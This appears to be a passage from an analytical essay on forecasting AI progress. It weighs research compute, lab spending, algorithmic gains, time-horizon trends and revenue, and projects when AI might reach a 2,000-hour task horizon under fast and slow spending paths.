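Spending may also explain more than METR's summary implies. METR ruled out faster growth in *training* compute. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, looks at all research compute, including experiments. When AI makes researchers more productive, they have more ideas to test, so the lab has good reason to buy more compute for testing them. Tadepalli uses a model in which:

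software progress ∝ labor^0.55 × research compute^0.45

If labor and research compute both double, progress doubles, and labor accounts for 55% of the gain on a logarithmic scale. Multiplying the 80% that METR credits to AI by 55% leaves 44% for AI itself. Tadepalli likewise concludes that AI's share is below half. Anthropic's total compute bill more than tripled between the first and third quarters of 2026, which is at least consistent with a large role for compute, but the share of the increase that went to research is not public.

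### Which trends to count once

A forecaster now has at least seven trends to choose from, and most of them are connected:

| Trend | Recent pace | Shares a cause with |
|---|---|---|
| Labs' compute spending | 3- to 4-fold a year | Revenue, which pays for part of it |
| Compute | 4.5-fold in 2025 at OpenAI | Spending |
| Algorithmic progress | About 3-fold a year | Compute, through experiments |
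| Pretraining loss | 7 times faster since February 2026 at OpenAI | Compute and algorithmic progress |
| Capability indices | Almost twice as fast since April 2024 | All of the above, plus reinforcement learning |
| Time horizon | About 10-fold a year since 2024 | Capability indices |
| Revenue | 7- to 10-fold a year at Anthropic, 3.4-fold at OpenAI | Capability, which attracts customers |

Seven trends that all point to fast progress are worth much less than seven independent pieces of evidence. If n estimates are equally reliable and the errors of any two have correlation r, they are worth:

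n ÷ (1 + (n − 1) × r)

independent estimates. With seven trends and a correlation of 0.8, that comes to 1.2. A forecaster who treats them as seven will be far too confident.

Algorithmic progress is the hardest to separate from the rest. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* compares three estimates, which imply that the compute needed for a given result halves every six to eight months. But many methods work better at larger scale. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, gives an invented example of a model design that reduces training compute by 10% at 10^20 FLOP and makes training four times as efficient at 10^25. A lab that moved from the smaller scale to the larger would record a big algorithmic gain, but most of it would come from having more compute. Davidson thinks this matters little if labs measure progress every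 few months, as he guesses they do, because scale hardly changes in that time. It matters more to a forecaster who compares models several years apart.

Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, tested methods and datasets from each year between 2019 and 2025 on small models, using up to 10^19 FLOP. Better data made training 12 times as efficient, and better model designs made it 3.7 times as efficient. The combined gain is 44-fold, or about 1.9-fold a year, well below the usual estimate of threefold. Some gains may appear only at scale, which would explain the gap, but the benchmarks were easy and the results noisy. The large gain from data also matters because compute spending leaves out what labs spend on data.

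A forecaster can multiply compute growth by algorithmic growth to get effective compute, as long as both slow down when spending does. They can then use loss to check the result, but shouldn't count it as a further reason to expect progress. They can also average the ECI and the time horizon into one estimate of the current pace. Revenue is most useful for judging how long the spending can continue.

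### A forecast under two spending paths

Trends in measured ability are the best guide to the next year or so, because they already reflect how the labs are using their compute. But they can't show when the money will run out, so for later years it makes sense to switch to inputs such as investment, compute spending and talent.

As an example, we forecast when AI will have a time horizon of one working year, or 2,000 hours, at 50% success. METR could not put an upper limit on the newest models' time horizons, so we assume a horizon of 40 hours at the end of 2026. The horizon then has to grow 50-fold.

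Growth in 2027 could follow the recent rate of tenfold a year or the older rate of 3.3-fold. The recent rate may be due in large part to a one-time expansion of reinforcement learning, but labs have also begun to get real help from AI. Weighting the two rates equally on a logarithmic scale gives 5.7-fold growth, which takes the horizon to about 230 hours by the end of 2027. It then has to grow another 8.7-fold.

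From 2028 the forecast follows compute, with the horizon growing at the same rate as research compute, as it did before 2024. Price-performance improves 1.3-fold a year. On the first path, spending on research compute keeps growing 2.5-fold a year, so compute grows 3.25-fold:

ln 8.7 ÷ ln 3.25 ≈ 1.8 years

On the second path, spending grows by only 23% a year, in line with the hyperscalers' operating cash flow. Compute then grows 1.6-fold a year, and the wait is 4.6 years. The table also shows two variations. In one, help from AI makes the horizon grow 1.5 times as fast, on a logarithmic scale, for the same growth in compute. In the other, the horizon is 160 hours at the end of 2026.

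| Assumptions | Fast spending | Slow spending from 2028 |
|---|---|---|
| Basic case | Late 2029 | Summer 2032 |
| More help from AI after 2027 | Early 2029 | Early 2031 |
| Horizon already 160 hours | Summer 2028 | Summer 2029 |

In the basic case, the spending path moves the forecast date by almost three years, but if the horizon is already 160 hours, it moves the date by only one year. A spending slowdown matters less the more capable AI is when it begins, so measuring today's models better may improve the forecast more than projecting spending better.

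Purchase commitments can help choose between the two paths. EconoTimes reports that Anthropic expects to incur $451.6 billion of its purchase commitments and leases by the end of 2030. If about $10 billion of that falls in late 2026, around $440 billion remains for the next four years. To reach that total, spending would have to grow by about 45% a year from the current $40 billion a year. That rate lies between the two paths and would give a date in mid-2031. The figure is closer to a minimum than a forecast because Anthropic can still sign more contracts, although it could also cancel some existing ones.

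A forecaster who thinks the two paths equally likely should report both dates, late 2029 and summer 2032, because their average, early 2031, matches neither path. The forecaster also shouldn't move the result earlier when capex hits a new record, since the fast path already includes record capex every year.

### Did forecasters miss money and capability together?

In October 2026 the writer Benjamin Todd scored 18 months of AI forecasts in *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*. Superforecasters had expected OpenAI and Anthropic to reach a combined $90 billion in annualized revenue by the end of 2026. By Todd's count, the two companies had reached $100 billion by July. Todd, who was more optimistic than most, had predicted that models would score 32% on FrontierMath, a benchmark of very hard mathematics problems, by the end of the year, but the models reached 94% by September.

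The misses were in the same direction, and spending forecasts erred that way too. TrendForce first predicted that cloud companies' capex would grow 24% in 2026, and eventually raised that to 106%. We would see this pattern if money, capability and revenue drive each other, but also if forecasters tend to underestimate change in anything to do with AI. Telling these explanations apart would require checking whether the people who were most wrong about revenue were also the most wrong about capability. The two examples above can't show that, because they come from different forecasters.

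The AI 2027 forecasts covered both spending and capability. Dean's estimates of the leading lab's compute and revenue for 2025 and 2026 were close. Mowshowitz puts the research speed-up that METR found at Anthropic several months ahead of the AI 2027 timeline. The forecasts were therefore roughly right on both inputs and capability, though they expected capability to arrive slightly later than it did. This is a single case, but it is more encouraging than the superforecasters' record.

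Todd found that AI experts forecast progress better than superforecasters but still expected it to be slower than it was, while company leaders were slightly too optimistic. Insiders can see unreleased models, which probably helps them more than any spending data would. Even some close observers were surprised in 2026. According to Mowshowitz, the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected AI to speed up research by only 1.15 to 1.3 times that year.

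### When to give spending less weight

The most telling evidence would come from a lab whose research compute grew more slowly while its models kept improving at the old pace. If progress is proportional to compute growth, halving that growth rate should stretch the time horizon's doubling time from seven months to fourteen. If the time horizon is still doubling every eight or nine months a year and a half later, after the lab has finished the projects already under way, spending deserves much less weight. Nobody has seen this yet because no leading lab has slowed its spending.

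If a lab stayed ahead for several generations of models with half its rivals' research compute, that would also be evidence against using spending as an indicator of progress. One leading model would be weak evidence, because having half the compute sets a lab back less than four months at the current pace. Staying ahead for two years would be hard to explain by luck or timing. The comparison has to use research compute, because a rival may need most of its extra chips to serve customers.

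AI-assisted research could also weaken the link between spending and progress. To test this, forecasters can check whether AI assistance still speeds up progress after accounting for the extra experiments that labs run. If Tadepalli is right that research compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration, money still matters a good deal even at a lab where AI does a lot of the work. If later data show labs speeding up with a fixed number of chips, forecasters should rely mainly on trends in measured capability and treat a fall in capex as only a minor reason to expect a delay.

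Rising prices are a reason to give less weight to dollars spent, but not to change one's view of compute. When half of a lab's bill is for short-term capacity bought at a premium, as Anthropic's was in the third quarter of 2026, chips or gigawatts are a better input to a forecast than dollars.
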